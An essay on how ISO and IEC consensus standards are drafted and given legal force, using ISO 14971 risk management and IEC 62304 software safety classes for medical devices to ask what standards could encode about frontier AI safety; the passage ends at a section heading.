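# What consensus standards bodies can and cannot encode about AI safety: lessons from medical device software

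## How consensus standards are written and how they gain legal force

A technical standard is a published document that fixes terms, procedures, measurements or limits for a product or an activity, so that different firms and inspectors can work to the same rules. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical and electronic equipment, publish most of the international standards for medical devices. Both are non-governmental organisations based in Geneva, and their members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain. ISO (2020) counted 165 national members and more than 23,500 standards and related documents in a guide for new committee members.

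Committees of interested parties write consensus standards. A committee seeks out objections and tries to settle them, but can adopt a standard without unanimous agreement. Standards are voluntary by default. One gains legal force only when a government attaches some advantage or duty to following it, as the United States and the European Union both did for medical devices before the end of the twentieth century. The EU is now doing the same for artificial intelligence and has asked European standards bodies to write standards that support its AI Act.

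### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC follow a common rulebook, the ISO/IEC Directives. The current edition (ISO/IEC, 2026) is the first to contain a single set of procedures for both organisations. The third edition of ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, is a convenient example of the stages of writing a standard, though some of the waiting periods have changed since.

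A new standard begins with a proposal, usually from a national body or another committee. The national bodies that participate actively in the relevant committee vote on it, normally over 12 weeks. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must also promise experts to do the work. A committee can decide to start a revision without such a ballot, as the ISO 14971 committee did in late 2016, according to BSI's *Revision of risk management standard released for public comment*.

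A working group of experts then writes a working draft and revises it until its members agree. The convener, or leader, of the group that revised ISO 14971 was Jos van Vroonhoven, a senior manager for standardisation at the device maker Philips Healthcare, according to Medtech Insight's *Benefit-Risk Is Front-And-Center In Latest Revision Of International Risk Management Standard*.

Next the text goes to the parent committee as a committee draft, and national bodies have at least eight weeks to comment. In each country a national committee shadows the international work, and the national body merges that committee's comments into one national position before sending it to ISO, as BSI explained in *Risk management requirements and guidance documents released for comment*. The parent committee must respond to every comment, and further drafts follow until its chair judges that consensus exists.

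The draft next becomes a draft international standard, and every national body in the organisation has 12 weeks to vote on it. Outsiders can usually read it and comment through their national body. ISO 14971 reached this stage in late July 2018, and the members of ISO and IEC approved the draft that November. If a draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise the national bodies vote once more, on a final draft that they can accept or reject but not change. This last ballot now takes six weeks, though it took eight for ISO 14971. Van Vroonhoven expected publication in the third quarter of 2019, but ISO published the standard in December.

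Under current rules, ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final ballot within 36 months, though the deadline can be extended once by up to 12 months. If a committee cannot settle the technical questions in time, it can instead publish a Technical Specification, which is intended for subjects still under development. For urgent needs, it can publish a Publicly Available Specification, which requires only a simple majority and lapses after six years at most unless the committee converts it into a more permanent document.

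A full standard has no fixed lifetime. The committee must review a first edition within five years. Each time the committee confirms the text, it can leave the standard unchanged for up to 12 more years. ISO confirmed the 2019 edition of ISO 14971 on 7 March 2025, according to ISS, the Serbian standards institute.

### Who votes and who drafts

Each country has one vote. A national body can join a committee as a participating member, with a duty to vote and contribute, or as an observer. National bodies that have not joined the committee may still vote on the draft international standard and the final draft. To pass, each draft needs at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members to be in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes to be against.

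Because a draft must meet both conditions, votes from countries that are not participating members can change the result. If only 30 participating members vote, 20 votes in favour satisfy the two-thirds condition, but the ten against are a third of the total, more than the quarter allowed, so the draft fails. It would need 23 in favour. If ten other countries also vote in favour, the same split of 20 to 10 among the participating members is enough, because ten is exactly a quarter of 40.

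The tally excludes abstentions and any vote against a draft that comes without technical comments. A country that opposes a draft on ethical or political grounds must therefore recast its objection as a technical one for its vote to count.

Participating members appoint the experts who write the text. Formally, these experts act in a personal capacity and do not represent their country, and working groups take no votes. International associations with a recognised link to the committee can also send people and submit comments, but they cannot vote at any stage. Employers usually pay for an expert's time and travel, which affects who attends.

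The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which organises much of the American input on medical devices, includes committee lists in its published standards. Its *Medical device software* (2016), the American edition of the software standard IEC 62304, lists fifty members of the software group. About thirty worked for companies that make or supply devices, drugs or health software, and about nine were consultants. Three came from hospitals, one from a university and one, a co-chair, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). No patients' organisation is listed. The members know how device software gets built. We cannot tell from their employers how any of them argued, but with this membership the group would have heard first about industry's practical difficulties.

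*IEC 62304 Ed. 2*, a 2019 paper by Värri, Kranz-Zuppan and de la Cruz, describes writing the new edition from inside the project team. The team had put three drafts to a vote, and the latest drew about fifty pages of comments. The team had to accept each comment, at least in part, or give reasons for rejecting it. It had also decided at the outset to avoid significant changes unless there was a compelling reason, because they would cost manufacturers money and might make regulators less willing to accept the new edition.

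### What "consensus" means

The Directives define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", reached by a process meant to take all views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. The definition, taken from an older ISO/IEC guide, includes a note that consensus need not imply unanimity.

The committee's leadership, mainly its chair, applies this definition. It decides which interests count as "concerned", whether an objection comes from an important part of them, and whether the objector has sustained it. If the objection fails either of the last two tests, the leadership records it and the work goes on. If it passes both, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it but does not have to succeed. An objector can appeal but has no veto. When the chair is unsure whether consensus exists,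 a two-thirds vote of the participating members may settle the matter.

In practice, a determined minority can slow a text down and often soften it, but cannot stop it alone. An objection counts for more when it has the backing of a large industry or several countries, which new research lacks. Värri and colleagues remarked that the scientific literature had little direct effect on their draft, and thought that radical ideas from researchers could easily get lost among the comments of national bodies and the need to fit with other standards. This is one project team's impression, but the procedure makes it plausible, because a committee has to answer the comments it receives and journal articles are not submitted as comments.

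### Four kinds of content

A standard can contain four quite different things, and one document often mixes them.

- **Vocabulary** fixes what words mean. ISO 14971:2019, for example, was the first edition of that standard to define "benefit", as a positive impact of using a device on a person's health, on patient management or on public health.
- **A process** is a series of things an organisation must do and record. Under IEC 62304, a manufacturer must plan, design, test, release and maintain medical device software through a set list of documented activities.
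- **A test method** fixes how to measure a property, so that different laboratories get the same result. IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment, specifies the circuit for measuring the small currents that leak from a device into a patient.
- **A limit value** separates an acceptable result from an unacceptable one. IEC 60601-1 allows at most 10 microamperes of leakage current, in normal use, through a part meant for direct contact with the heart.

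Limit values are the hardest to agree on, and they depend on test methods, since a limit in microamperes is of little use if laboratories measure the current differently. AAMI notes that agreeing on tests alone can take up a considerable part of a committee's work, even for a standard that only requires manufacturers to disclose how a device performs. When a committee does set minimum safety criteria, AAMI expects it to supply a test that can settle disputes and to record its reasons. The Directives partly allow for this by not counting the time laboratories spend comparing their results towards the 36 months.

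A process standard avoids the difficulty by letting others set the number. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk, but ISO states explicitly that the standard does not specify an acceptable level, because that depends on the device and its use. Manufacturers therefore have to work out which process and device-specific standards to combine, as BSI's *The third edition of ISO 14971 and its relation to other standards* advises.

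To encode a safety requirement is to write it so that two competent assessors, working separately, would agree on whether a manufacturer has met it. "The device shall be safe" is too vague for that, but the leakage limit is precise enough if the measuring circuit is specified. Assessors can also easily agree on whether a manufacturer has met the duty to write down criteria for acceptable risk, since they only need to check that a document exists and has the right contents. They may still disagree about whether the criteria are any good, and the standard gives no way to settle this. Drafters know the problem in general terms. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), a guide to writing requirements that others can check, includes the comparability of assessment results among its five principles.

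### Two routes to legal force

European Union laws on products such as medical devices set essential requirements and leave the technical detail to standards, an arrangement that dates from the "New Approach" of 1985. As the European Commission, the EU's executive, explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, it begins by requesting a standard from one or more of the European standards organisations CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The resulting harmonised standard can adopt an ISO or IEC text. Commission staff may attend the meetings and advise on the law, but they do not draft. If they find that the finished text reflects the law, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Manufacturers who follow the standard then have a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities presume they meet the legal requirements it covers. A standard may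 not cover all the requirements. IEC 62304 was on the harmonised list for medical devices in 2019, but Värri and colleagues cautioned that it did not necessarily cover everything in the device directive. Since 2016, EU courts have treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, which has made the Commission more careful about what it accepts.

In the United States, a 1997 statute lets the FDA recognise all or part of an existing standard, even if it did not request the standard, as evidence that a device meets certain requirements. A manufacturer who declares that a device conforms to a recognised consensus standard can usually send the agency less test data on the points the standard covers, but the agency still decides whether the device may go on sale. Recognition can come quickly. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy, the FDA recognised the third edition of ISO 14971 in December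 2019, the month it appeared. But recognition does not make a standard compulsory. Medtech Insight reported early in 2019 that the FDA strongly endorsed the risk management guidelines in ISO 14971 but could not require manufacturers to use them.

Neither citation by the Commission nor recognition by the FDA adds technical content to a standard. If a committee has left a limit open, it stays open unless the regulator fills the gap by other means.

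### The question for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Unlike with most medical devices, nobody fully knows these models' abilities and failures when developers release them. The maker of an infusion pump, which delivers fluids or drugs to a patient at a controlled rate, can state the pump's purpose and list most of the ways it might do harm. The developer of a frontier model can't do either with much confidence, because users keep finding new uses for it.

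Some safety requirements for frontier AI models could easily be written so that competent assessors would agree on compliance, such as a requirement that developers keep a record of every safety test they run. Others would need groundwork that a committee cannot supply by negotiation. Before assessors could agree that a model does not deceive the people who test it, they would need a common test for deception and a common view of how much is too much. Decades of medical device standards show what committees do when they cannot agree on a numerical limit.

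## ISO 14971: a method for managing risk that leaves the limit to the manufacturer

ISO 14971 sets out how a manufacturer should identify the ways its device could hurt someone, estimate how likely and serious each harm is, reduce the risks, and keep monitoring the device after sale. The committee has let the manufacturer decide what level of risk is acceptable since the first full edition, which AAMI's *Medical devices* (2000) reproduces.

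### From EN 1441 to the third edition

ISO 14971 grew out of European law. According to Hovestadt, in *Risk Management in Medical Devices and Artificial Intelligence*, directives of 1990 and 1993 made risk analysis a legal duty for device makers, and European standards writers developed EN 1441 alongside those directives. The European Commission had asked for EN 1441 and cited it in the Official Journal in May 1998, so manufacturers who followed it were presumed to conform to the directives' requirements on risk analysis.

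EN 1441 covered only risk analysis. A manufacturer could use it to identify hazards and estimate risks, but it gave no procedure for reducing those risks or deciding when they were low enough. Van Vroonhoven, the working group's convener, remarks in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* that the directives offered little more help on that point.

Meanwhile, two international groups had started work on the same subject. ISO's committee on quality management for medical devices set up one, and the IEC set up the other in early 1995 because the people revising IEC 60601-1 wanted to bring risk management into it. Several experts sat on both, so ISO and the IEC merged them into Joint Working Group 1, which met in Chicago that October. This account comes from *Building Good Fences* by Miller, who interviewed Harvey Rudolph, an FDA physicist and co-author of the standard.

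The group first planned a standard in several parts and published the part on risk analysis, a minimally edited version of EN 1441, as ISO 14971-1 in 1998. Rudolph had thought the original scope far too narrow, but colleagues advised him not to object because standards work achieves its aims gradually. They proved right when it became clear that Europe and other jurisdictions would require risk management as a whole. The group then dropped the separate parts and wrote one document, which ISO published in December 2000. European manufacturers wanted it because they were already doing risk analysis and hoped to see competitors held to the same rules. The FDA's device centre wanted it partly to bring smaller American firms into better compliance.

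The process has changed little since. In 2003 ISO added an explanation of the committee's reasons without changing any requirements. The 2007 edition was a response to manufacturers who had found the risk concepts hard to apply. In *The Risk Business*, written shortly before that edition appeared, Lunenfeld expected much longer annexes but no substantive change to the requirements. When work on the third edition began in 2016, ISO's Technical Management Board told the working group not to revise the process, as group member Ed Bills reports in Greenlight Guru's *Sneak Peek Into the ISO 14971 Revision Process* (2018). The 2019 edition defined a few more terms, made clear that the process also covers data security, and tightened the steps on overall risk and on information collected after sale.

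According to Bills, the 2000 and 2007 editions both passed unanimously at ISO and the IEC. He knew of no other standard with that record. It probably helped that the text let each country and company set its own limit, which gave them less to vote against.

### Who sat on the working group

The published standard does not name the people who wrote it, but partial records exist. The group met in early 1996 at the headquarters of the device maker Dräger in Lübeck, Germany. Miller lists the participants as manufacturers, the European Commission, the FDA, the American testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories, notified bodies (private organisations that EU states designate to assess products or manufacturers before sale), and one practising physician.

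In 2000 AAMI listed 27 members of the American group that contributed to the work. Sixteen worked for manufacturers, five for consultancies and two for universities, and Rudolph, the group's co-chair, was listed under the FDA. AAMI's *Medical devices* (2019) lists more than fifty members for the third edition, with a consultant and an FDA official as co-chairs. Neither list includes a patients' organisation.

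The international group, which van Vroonhoven has led since 2016, drew 36 representatives from 16 countries to its London meeting in April 2018. Japan's device regulator, PMDA, also took part in the revision, according to its *ISO 14971 Ed.3*. CEN had no official role, although several European countries sent people.

Manufacturers were the largest bloc, at least on the American side, and a fixed risk limit would have bound them. But regulators attended from the start and helped to lead the American group, so industry can't have left the limit out without their knowledge.

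### The process, step by step

The 2019 edition first requires top management to set a policy for choosing the company's criteria for acceptable risk. The policy must take account of regulations where the device will be sold, relevant international standards, the state of the art and the known concerns of interested parties. For each device, the manufacturer then writes a risk management plan that contains the criteria. The manufacturer sets the criteria before the analysis because otherwise it could look at its risk estimates and choose a limit that the device already meets.

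**Intended use.** The manufacturer describes what the device is for, which patients it will treat, and who will operate it and where. An infusion pump, for example, might be intended for hospital nurses to give opioid painkillers to adults. The manufacturer must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a nurse entering 50 millilitres an hour instead of the intended 5.0. It then lists the features that affect safety, such as flow accuracy.

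A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance in which someone is exposed to it. The opioid in the pump is always a hazard. A hazardous situation arises when the pump is connected to a patient and runs at ten times the prescribed rate. This may lead to harm if the patient stops breathing, but a nurse may notice in time to prevent it. Jeremy Tinkler, a member of the working group, says that even specialists confuse these terms in *Managing risk for medical devices*, a series published by the clinical research company ICON.

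**Estimating the risk.** Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The manufacturer can split the probability in two:

P = P1 × P2

Here P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. Both the split and the use of numbers are optional. The committee avoided recommending numerical estimates because good data are often lacking, and a manufacturer may use words such as "remote" or "occasional" instead. Because there was no agreed way to estimate the rate of software faults, the 2000 edition advised judging their risk by severity.

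ISO 14971 lets manufacturers use any method to estimate risk. Tinkler recalls experts on toxicology and clinical trials who thought the standard had nothing to do with their work because they believed it required failure modes and effects analysis, which traces what happens when single components fail. Once they understood that it prescribed no technique, they found that their usual methods already complied.

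**Evaluation.** The manufacturer compares each risk estimate with the criteria in its plan. Many companies use a chart of probability against severity, divided into acceptable and unacceptable zones. Van Vroonhoven cautions that a chart alone is not enough, because the criteria must also reflect regulations and other standards.

If a risk is too high, the manufacturer must first try to design it out, for example by using a pump mechanism that physically cannot run at a dangerous speed. If that is impossible, it must add protective measures, such as an alarm or a locked maximum dose. Warnings, instructions and training come last. The manufacturer must verify that each measure is in the final design and that it works. It must also check that the measure has not created a new hazard, as an alarm might if it sounded so often that nurses ignored it.

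The manufacturer then estimates the remaining risk, called residual risk, and compares it with the criteria again. If the risk is still too high and further reduction is not practicable, the manufacturer may weigh it against the device's medical benefits. A company can therefore sell a device that fails its own criteria if the benefits outweigh the risk. Otherwise, it must change the design, restrict the intended use or abandon the device.

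**Overall benefit and risk.** Many small risks can add up to a large one, so the manufacturer must also judge them all together. Under the 2007 edition, it first compared the total risk with its criteria and considered the benefits only if the total did not meet them. Since 2019 it has weighed overall residual risk against benefit in a single step, using a method and criteria set beforehand in its plan. It must tell users about any significant remaining risks.

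Before sale, the manufacturer reviews whether it has carried out its risk management plan and signs a report. After sale, it must actively collect information from users, suppliers and public sources, about similar products as well as its own. It must reopen the analysis if it learns of a new hazard, a risk worse than it estimated, or safer technology, and it may also have to act on devices already in use. The committee's 2003 explanation described risk management before sale as imperfect because it starts from an idea of a device that nobody has yet built.

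Almost every requirement in the 2000 edition ends with the same instruction to check compliance by inspecting the risk management file, so an assessor can make these checks without running the pump.

### One pump, two verdicts

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the criteria. Suppose that a hospital infusion pump runs at ten times the intended rate once in every 100,000 infusions because of keying errors that nobody catches at once, and that one in 20 of these overdoses causes serious injury. Then P1 is 0.00001, P2 is 0.05, and their product P is 0.0000005, or one serious injury in every two million infusions.

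If hospitals use 50,000 of these pumps 100 times each a year, they give five million infusions a year. The expected number of serious injuries is five million divided by two million, or 2.5 a year. For a single pump, the yearly probability of a serious injury is 100 divided by two million, or 1 in 20,000.

Two manufacturers could have the same pump and the same estimates but set different limits for severe harm. The two limits used here come from MEDTEQ's *ISO 14971*, an essay by an auditor who had found companies using each of them.

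| | Manufacturer A | Manufacturer B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable probability of serious injury | 1 in 100,000 per infusion | 1 in 1,000,000 per pump per year |
| Estimate for this pump, in the same units | 1 in 2,000,000 per infusion | 1 in 20,000 per pump per year |
| Verdict | Acceptable: 20 times below the limit | Unacceptable: 50 times above the limit |
| Injuries a year among 50,000 pumps exactly at the limit | 50 | 0.05, or one in 20 years |

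The two limits differ by a factor of 1,000 for a pump used 100 times a year, which matches MEDTEQ's rough figure for the gap between companies. The gap is hard to see partly because manufacturers may express probability per use, per procedure, per device or per hour. Over five million infusions, a strict-sounding limit of one in 100,000 per infusion allows about 50 events.

Both manufacturers can conform to ISO 14971. Each has a policy, set its criteria before the analysis, estimated the risk, compared it with the criteria and filed the results. Manufacturer B must now reduce the risk. Suppose it adds a maximum dose that nurses cannot override, and this prevents 19 out of 20 overdoses. The expected injuries fall to one in eight years, which is still 2.5 times B's limit. B can still sell the pump if it shows that further reduction is impracticable and that the benefits outweigh the risk. Manufacturer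 A could have added the same maximum dose, but its own criteria did not require it to.

An assessor could still challenge A. If competing pumps all have a dose limit, the assessor can argue that A's policy ignores the state of the art. The law may also demand more than the standard. The Johner Institute, in its advice on writing risk policies, points out that regulation already requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, regardless of cost. Under such a rule, A would have to explain why it left out the dose limit, even though its pump had passed. But that rule contains no number either, so although the assessor can ask whether A could have done more, there is no agreed basis for saying that 2.5 serious injuries a year are too many.

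### Why the committee set no limit

The 2003 explanation reports "significant debate" over what makes a risk acceptable and gives two reasons for not setting an acceptable level. The standard covers so many kinds of devices and situations that a single level would be meaningless, and local laws, customs and values are better suited to defining acceptable risk for a particular culture or region.

The first reason is hard to dispute, because ISO 14971 applies to both thermometers and artificial heart valves. Surgeons and patients would accept a risk of death from a valve that would be unacceptable from a thermometer, and a limit strict enough for thermometers would ban the valves. One of the Johner Institute's example company policies allows no device to pose a risk of catastrophic harm such as death. The institute notes that a company with this policy might be unable to sell some devices.

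The second reason is that deciding which risks are acceptable requires value judgments, and a committee of engineers and regulatory specialists has no special authority to make them for every country that uses its standards. According to the standard's introduction, doctors, hospitals, governments, manufacturers, patients and the public may each value the same risk differently. People mind a risk more or less depending on whether they chose it, whether someone was negligent and whether it falls on a vulnerable group.

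Another argument for leaving numbers out of a general standard is practical, since regulators build on the text and it then becomes very hard to change. In 2021 the management boards of ISO and the IEC tried to give all industries one definition of risk, "the effect of uncertainty on objectives", which covers good outcomes as well as bad. The device sector refused because health regulations already used the sector's own definition, based on harm. The boards gave up well before their three-year deadline, as Tinkler recounts in another part of ICON's *Managing risk for medical devices* (2025). A numerical limit might have become just as hard to change, even after better technology had made it too lax.

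Other committees are free to set limits for particular devices. Van Vroonhoven explains that a manufacturer who follows a device-specific standard can normally treat the risks it covers as acceptable, unless there is evidence to the contrary. This works well for established dangers such as electric shock, but it helps less with new devices, which have no such standard yet. Some device committees have also left the decision to manufacturers. The 2005 standard for heart valves told manufacturers to reduce each risk to a "broadly acceptable" level or, failing that, to one as low as reasonably practicable. That limit was vague, and Tinkler reports that by 2012 the committee had replaced it with an instruction to run a risk management programme under ISO 14971.

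### The case against leaving it to manufacturers

One objection to letting manufacturers set the limit is that they profit from selling the device and do not bear the injuries. Under the 2000 edition's guidance, manufacturers were to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable, but a measure counted as impracticable if it would make the device "an unsound economic proposition". In 2012 the European Commission objected that following ISO 14971 did not guarantee compliance with European requirements on risk. The 2019 edition leaves the choice of approach to the company's policy, subject to local law. According to a note quoted by Outsourced Pharma (2020), the policy can aim for risks as low as reasonably practicable, as low as reasonably achievable, or as low as possible without harming the balance of benefit and risk.

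MEDTEQ makes a different criticism, which would apply even to an entirely honest manufacturer. Companies set their limits one hazardous situation at a time, but a patient is exposed to every hazardous situation in every device used in treatment. If all manufacturers accepted a severe event once in 100,000 uses for each situation, MEDTEQ estimates that a typical hospital would see one daily. Even a limit of one in a million a year would allow 70,000 deaths a year if 350 million Americans each had 20 electrical devices, and each device had ten ways to kill, all with exactly that probability. The step on overall residual risk deals with part of this problem by requiring a manufacturer to add up the risks of its own device, but nobody has to add up the risks of different manufacturers' devices.

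MEDTEQ puts the actual death rate from shocks, burns and fires far lower, at well below one in 100 million per device per year for each situation. It gives no source, but if the figure is even roughly right, manufacturers do far better than their written limits require. MEDTEQ credits ordinary engineering habits, such as fitting parts rated for several times the load they will carry. It also thinks that companies often overestimate probabilities by a factor of 10 to 1,000, which partly offsets their lax limits. On this view, the limits matter mainly in hard cases, where safety conflicts with cost or performance and a generous limit allows a company to stop reducing risk early.

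These observations also weaken the case for writing a numerical limit into the standard, because an assessor would struggle to check it. Take manufacturer B's limit of one serious injury per million pump-years. Even with no injuries, it would take about three million pump-years of use to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was below the limit, which is 60 years for 50,000 pumps. Manufacturer A's limit is testable only because it is so lax. The test would require 300,000 infusions without an injury, and hospitals would complete that many in about three weeks. If the standard set a strict limit for rare and severe harms, assessors would still have to rely on estimates in a file.

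The committee could have narrowed the differences between companies' limits without setting one limit for everything. It could have required manufacturers to state their criteria in common units, publish them, or justify them against the record of similar devices. The 2000 edition suggested comparison with devices already in use, but only as one possible method in a non-binding annex.

According to Outsourced Pharma, manufacturers have had essentially the same duty to have a policy for acceptable risk since 2000, but nobody explained it further until ISO published the first edition of its guidance report, ISO/TR 24971, in 2013. ISO added an annex to the 2020 edition on how the policy, the criteria, risk control and evaluation relate to each other, and Outsourced Pharma welcomed the annex's examples. The report sets no requirements, so a company can conform to ISO 14971 without following it.

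## IEC 62304: rules for how medical software is built

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. Some died and others were seriously injured. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from public documents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. Leveson later pointed out that no authority ever officially investigated the accidents, so outsiders have only partial information about how the manufacturer developed and checked the software.

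The Therac-25 relied mostly on software to prevent a dangerous beam, while an earlier model had hardware that blocked one whatever the computer did. In two of the accidents, at a hospital in Texas, an operator corrected a typing mistake within a few seconds, but the software missed the change and the machine fired with the wrong settings. The manufacturer's first safety analysis had ignored the software, according to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, a summary of the lessons. When the problems started, investigators looked only at the hardware.

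Leveson and Turner concluded that good basic software engineering "will not prevent all software errors" but is the least a manufacturer should do. They wrote that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, such as a situation nobody had considered, and thought the Therac-25 was unusual in having coding errors at all. A standard can easily require companies to follow basic practice, but it is much harder to write a rule that stops them from overlooking a situation in the requirements.

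### From a general software standard to a medical one

In 1995 ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 12207, a software standard for any industry. It divides software work into processes, each process into activities, and each activity into tasks. An AAMI committee adapted it for medical devices as ANSI/AAMI SW68, which was approved as an American national standard in June 2001.

AAMI wanted both safe software and quicker reviews. The FDA had indicated that software standards might reduce the material manufacturers had to submit before sale, so the committee tried to identify the minimum work that would give confidence in the software. It omitted the general standard's rules on topics like management and training because device makers already needed a quality management system, and it relied on ISO 14971 for risk analysis. It also required at least one person who worked directly on the software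 to take part in the risk analysis of the whole device. That rule would have made it harder for the makers of the Therac-25 to leave software out of their analysis.

SW68 had two levels of compliance. It required the full list of tasks for software that could cause a hazard or controlled a risk, such as the software in a bedside monitor. It required a shorter list for software that did neither, such as the software in a digital thermometer or a surgical lamp. AAMI warned that even the full list might not be enough for software that could kill or seriously injure someone.

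A joint working group of the IEC and ISO based IEC 62304 on SW68. The new standard replaced the two levels with three safety classes and dropped the separate processes for documentation and verification, moving some of their requirements elsewhere. All 23 participating ISO members that voted approved the first edition, published in May 2006. All 30 that voted approved the 2015 amendment. The group was already working on a second edition by then.

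The international standard also dropped validation. Validating software means checking that the finished product suits its intended users and setting, while verifying it means checking that each stage of the work meets that stage's requirements. The American standard, SW68, required a validation plan and documented tests, but IEC 62304 does not cover validation or final release, even for a device that consists entirely of software.

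This was deliberate, according to Team-NB's *Frequently Asked Questions related to the Implementation of EN 62304:2006* (2013), a guide for notified bodies and manufacturers that uses the standard's European number. IEC 60601-1 covers validation for software built into electrical equipment. In 2013 there was no equivalent standard for stand-alone medical software, but its makers had to validate their designs if they followed the quality management standard ISO 13485.

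### Who sat on the American committees

AAMI printed the names of its software committee's members in SW68, and those of the successor group's members in the American edition of IEC 62304 that includes the amendment. The table counts full members by listed employer and excludes alternates.

| Affiliation | 2001 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Makers and suppliers of devices, drugs or health software | 18 | 31 |
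| Consultants | 3 | 9 |
| Trade associations | 2 | 0 |
| Test laboratories | 1 | 0 |
| FDA | 1 | 1 |
| Hospitals | 0 | 3 |
| Other organisations linked to hospitals | 0 | 2 |
| Universities | 0 | 1 |
| Patients' organisations | 0 | 0 |
| Not stated | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **25** | **50** |

Companies held 72% of the seats in 2001 and 62% in 2016. This drop overstates the decline in industry's presence, because some of the new consultants had come from industry. Sherman Eagles, a co-chair in both years, worked for the device maker Medtronic in 2001 and for a consultancy in 2016. Mary Beth McDonald had moved from the heart device maker St. Jude Medical to a consultancy under her own name. Another 2016 consultant, Donna-Bea Tillman, had been an alternate for the regulator, the FDA, in 2001.

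The other co-chair in both years was John Murray of the FDA. AAMI notes that federal officials' participation does not mean the government endorses the result. As with ISO 14971, though, the FDA helped lead the American group and must have known what the text left out.

Both lists describe American groups. The 2001 committee wrote SW68 itself, but its successor contributes to the international text only by sending American views and experts to the joint working group, according to the page for AAMI's *Software Working Group*. IEC 62304 does not list that group's members, so readers cannot work out its balance of interests from the standard. American influence on the group was probably strong, since the work started from an American text and AAMI ran the secretariats of both parent committees.

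### The three safety classes

Under IEC 62304, the manufacturer assigns each software system a class based on the worst harm it could contribute to. An injury is serious if it threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. The definitions below follow the 2015 amendment, and the tasks follow OpenRegulatory's *IEC 62304:2006 Mapping of Requirements to Documents*, a template for manufacturers that shows which clauses apply to each class. A software unit is the smallest part the manufacturer divides its program into.

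| Class | When it applies | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A | The software cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or the risk is acceptable once protection outside the software is counted | Plan the work, write down the requirements, test the complete system, keep track of versions, deal with problem reports, maintain the software after release |
| B | The risk is unacceptable even with that protection, but the possible harm is not serious | Everything in class A, and also document the architecture, check each unit, test the units as they are combined, analyse how the software could contribute to hazards |
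| C | The risk is unacceptable even with that protection, and the possible harm is death or serious injury | Everything in class B, and also write a detailed design for each unit and interface, plan which coding standards and tools to use, apply extra criteria before accepting a unit |

A higher class requires more work and more records, but it does not require the finished software to perform better. Team-NB states that neither European regulation nor the standard links this class to the device's legal risk class, so the manufacturer has to determine each separately.

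A manufacturer can divide its software into parts and classify them separately, so that a pump's screen menus, for example, need less paperwork than the code that controls the motor. If it treats several parts as a group, it must apply the highest class among them or record its reasons for using a lower one.

To set the class, the manufacturer has to assume that the software will fail. The first edition put the probability of failure at 100 percent because, as the Johner Institute quotes it, there was no agreement on how to determine the probability of software failures with traditional statistical methods. The 2015 amendment replaced the sentence stating this rule with a decision chart that still puts the probability at 1 for choosing a class. The institute, which calls the rule highly problematic, nevertheless reports that the amendment deleted it.

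People often misread this rule as meaning that harm is certain, according to Medical Device HQ's training video *An overview of the IEC 62304 standard and software safety classifications*. In the ISO 14971 formula, the rule fixes only one factor in P1, the probability of a hazardous situation. Something outside the software may still prevent that situation, and if nothing does, the probability that it leads to harm (P2) may be small.

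The first edition based the class on the severity of harm alone, and a manufacturer could lower it from C to B or from B to A only by adding outside hardware protection, according to LDRA's *IEC 62304 Technical Briefing*. Since the 2015 amendment, an independent software system or a hospital procedure can also lower the class.

### Classifying a pump's dosing software

The hospital infusion pump from the previous section shows how the rule works. Suppose it gives one opioid painkiller, at one strength, to adults, and its dosing software sets the motor's speed. The figures are again invented.

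In the worst case, the software runs the pump's motor ten times too fast. If the pump has no independent protection, the manufacturer must assume that this failure will happen. If one in 20 such overdoses causes serious injury, the probability of serious injury is therefore also one in 20. No sensible criteria would accept that risk, so the software belongs in class C.

Now suppose that the manufacturer adds a limiter, a simple electronic circuit without any software. It measures the flow and cuts power to the motor above 10 millilitres an hour, a rate that is safe for any patient who might use this pump. The circuit fails to act once in every 100,000 times it is needed. The software failure still counts as certain, but an overdose now requires the circuit to fail as well:

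1 × 0.00001 × 0.05 = 0.0000005, or one serious injury in two million infusions

This is the same risk as in the earlier example, so it is acceptable under manufacturer A's limit but not under manufacturer B's, and B's software stays in class C. The same code in the same pump therefore needs a detailed design document at B but perhaps not at A. Because ISO 14971 lets manufacturers choose their own limit, their choice can change what IEC 62304 requires of them.

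Manufacturer A still has to consider other ways the software could contribute to harm. If the software stopped the motor, the limiter would do nothing, and the patient might be in pain until a nurse arrived. If the company judged that risk unacceptable but the harm not serious, the software would be in class B. It could be in class A only if something outside the software, such as a separate alarm circuit, made this risk acceptable too.

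The limiter also has to suit the hazard. If the manufacturer had set it at 60 millilitres an hour so that the pump could deliver other drugs, it would not have stopped a tenfold overdose of 50 instead of 5.0. The software would then have stayed in class C despite the extra hardware.

According to the Johner Institute, a check inside the dosing program would count as a way to reduce the risk but would not lower the class. A second program on its own hardware could lower it, and so could a nurse who checks the values before the infusion starts. The manufacturer would usually need usability tests to show that the nurse's checks work.

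Assessors need to look closely at claims of independence. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where manufacturers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

Under the certain-failure rule, careful coding and testing cannot lower the software's class, so a company that wants less paperwork has to add the kind of protection outside the software that the Therac-25 lacked. This incentive may do more for patients than some of the documents the standard requires.

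### Software from elsewhere and software from before

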